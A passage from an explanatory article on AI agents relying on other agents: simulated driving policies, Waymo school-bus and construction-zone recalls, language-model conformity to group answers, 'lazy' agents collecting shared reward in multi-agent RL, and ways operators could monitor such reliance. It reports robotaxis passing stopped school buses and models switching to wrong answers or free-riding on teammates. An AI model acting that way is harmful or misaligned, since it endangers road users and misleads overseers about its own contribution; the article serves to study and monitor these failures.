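| Imitation, 52 days of human driving | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |

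Training with half an hour of human driving data reduced the number of collisions a policy caused by about two thirds. Policies trained with human data kept a greater distance and gave way more often, while those trained without it drove through narrow gaps. The policies with human data were also slower, averaging 64 steps per episode instead of 38, so part of the improvement may come from general caution rather than from learning more about how people drive.

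Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies directly among recorded traffic. These policies caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenarios when driving among recordings, but in 0.8% to 1.2% when driving among copies of themselves. Like the re-matched pricing agents, they did best with the co-players they had trained with. In the 200 hardest scenarios, even the policies that used human data caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time, although some of these collisions were probably unavoidable.

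Two related projects suggest that the choice of training traffic matters, but that its effect varies. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play drivers may be unable to coordinate safely with people, and uses a large model of human driving to guide them. *DriveZero* (2026) compared two reinforcement learning setups. One trained a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic, and the other used self-play, adding as many as ten cars that shared the first car's policy. Self-play had no consistent advantage across six tests, even with twice as many training updates.

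All these results come from simulation. Recorded drivers never yield, and rule-based ones follow a fixed formula, so neither responds to an unfamiliar car as real drivers do.

### Recalls and investigations

Official documents on Waymo's robotaxis describe several errors involving other vehicles, but none is a clear case of a robotaxi making a mistake because it followed other traffic. Waymo also doesn't state in its filings how the relevant software was trained, so these incidents are not evidence about reinforcement learning in particular.

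The closest case is a recall of 3,067 Waymo cars over their behaviour around school buses, which drivers in the United States must not pass while the stop arm is out. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking school buses and other priority vehicles. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others intended to do. The software in some cars that had stopped for a school bus then classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the cars drove on. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

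In these cases, the car acted on an inference about another vehicle's intentions instead of obeying a signal it was supposed to obey. The error partly resembles the confident misreading of a new partner, although the cars were not copying anyone. Waymo's correction stopped the cars from prioritizing clearing the way over staying still for the bus.

Other traffic was also present on January 12, 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote operator whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, another car then passed the bus before the operator wrongly answered "No". The Waymo car drove on, and six vehicles passed the bus in all. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) instead reports that passing vehicles prompted the car to ask. If so, traffic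 reduced the car's confidence in what it had detected, but the car still moved only after the operator's wrong answer.

Two further recalls have other stated causes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that drove into freeway construction zones, seven of them in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day. Waymo attributes this to cars failing to recognise the zones or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reports another recall in November, after California had barred the company from the state's freeways.

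The seven cars illustrate a risk for any system that treats other vehicles' behaviour as evidence. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same place, so several of them entering a closed lane should not count as independent evidence that the lane is open.

### Language models and group pressure

The same problem arises when language models read one another's answers. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after hearing actors all give the same wrong answer. Many repeated it, although the right answer was easy to see. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) and *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) study this kind of conformity in language models.

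Changing an answer to match the group is sometimes correct. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and three other models, each right 70% of the time, all give the opposite answer. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of their answer are (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1, against 4 to 1 for the model's own. The group is then right 76% of the time, so the model should switch.

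If the other three are copies that always make the same errors, they count as one opinion. The odds in their favour are then only 7 to 3, and the group is right 37% of the time, so the model should keep its answer. When an experimenter scripts three wrong answers, a model that switches may have a sound reason, because it had no way of knowing that the others were unreliable.

A more informative test would show the model how often the others had been right before, and vary that record. A model that weighs evidence should switch answers less often as the record gets worse. If it switches just as often, it is following the group regardless of how reliable the group is, like the GoalCycle3D agent paired with the anti-expert.

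Even that result would not show where the habit came from, because a language model learns from human text and from feedback on its answers before anyone places it in a group. It may therefore conform without having earned reward by following another agent.

### Teams trained together

Some researchers use reinforcement learning to train several language models as a team. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports that some agents in such teams become "lazy". The paper traces this to the loss used in multi-turn GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that did better than average.

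When agents share a reward, it can be hard to tell which of them earned it. If one agent solves the problem and the other adds nothing, both may still receive credit for a correct answer. The paper's remedy includes a measure of each agent's causal influence. This measure is inspired by the Shapley value, which is the average amount a member adds to a team across every order in which the members could join.

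For example, suppose a solver gets 70% of problems right alone, a planner gets none, and together they get 74%. The planner adds nothing if it comes first and 4 points if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2. The solver's is 72, the average of 70 and 74. The paper also adds a reward for restarting a line of reasoning, and reports that its method reduces laziness and outperforms strong single-agent and multi-agent alternatives.

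Laziness differs slightly from copying, since an agent can contribute little without following anyone, but both leave a team dependent on one member. Swapping that member would reveal the dependence. In the example, if the solver were replaced by one that gets 40% right alone, the team might fall to about that level, unless the planner had learned to do more for a weaker partner. A contribution score from the original team cannot show which would happen, because it measures what the planner adds to the original solver.

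### Monitoring in use

Operators could look for reliance in a running system by recording what an agent does when its own evidence and its neighbours' behaviour suggest different actions. Cases where they agree are uninformative because the agent would act the same way whichever it followed.

The effect of relying on other agents is easiest to measure with language models, because each model can give an answer before it reads the others' answers and then answer again. The net gain from reading the others' answers is (W − R)/n, where W is the number of answers that change from wrong to right, R is the number that change from right to wrong, and n is the number of questions. A model that corrects 70 answers and makes 30 right answers wrong in 1,000 questions gains four percentage points. If the gain turns negative after a teammate is replaced, the model is relying too much on the new teammate.

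A car has no first answer to record, because its software usually combines all the evidence at once. A fleet operator would need a separate estimate based only on direct evidence, such as the output of a detector for flashing lights or lane closures. The operator could then list every time the detector indicated "stop" but the car followed nearby vehicles that kept going. The Austin incident suggests that the record should also cover remote operators, who may see the same traffic and draw the same wrong conclusion.

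The rate at which the cue and the partner disagree is useful even before anyone knows which was right. In the left-or-right task, the rate is 23% with an expert and 77% with an anti-expert. Suppose an alarm goes off when the cue and the partner disagree in at least 10 of 20 rounds. If the rounds are independent, it will give a false alarm less than 1% of the time with an expert and detect an anti-expert more than 99% of the time. Disagreement rates differ less between real co-players, so an operator would need more data.

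Operators should also report performance separately for each type of co-player, as Cornelisse and colleagues do for copies of the policy and recorded traffic. Suppose a car makes an error in 0.5% of encounters with familiar kinds of driver and 5% of encounters with an unfamiliar kind. If the unfamiliar kind makes up one encounter in 20, the overall error rate is about 0.7%, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that errors are ten times as frequent with the unfamiliar kind. For language models, the categories would include the teammate's model and version, and whether its answer was correct.

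Waymo's school-bus recall shows that this kind of record can reveal a fault early. Field monitoring captured the first known event, on September 22, 2025, which led to no citation. In October, engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which the cars were passing school buses and traced it to the new software. Breaking that rate down by what nearby vehicles were doing could show whether the cars made the error more often when other vehicles had just passed the bus.
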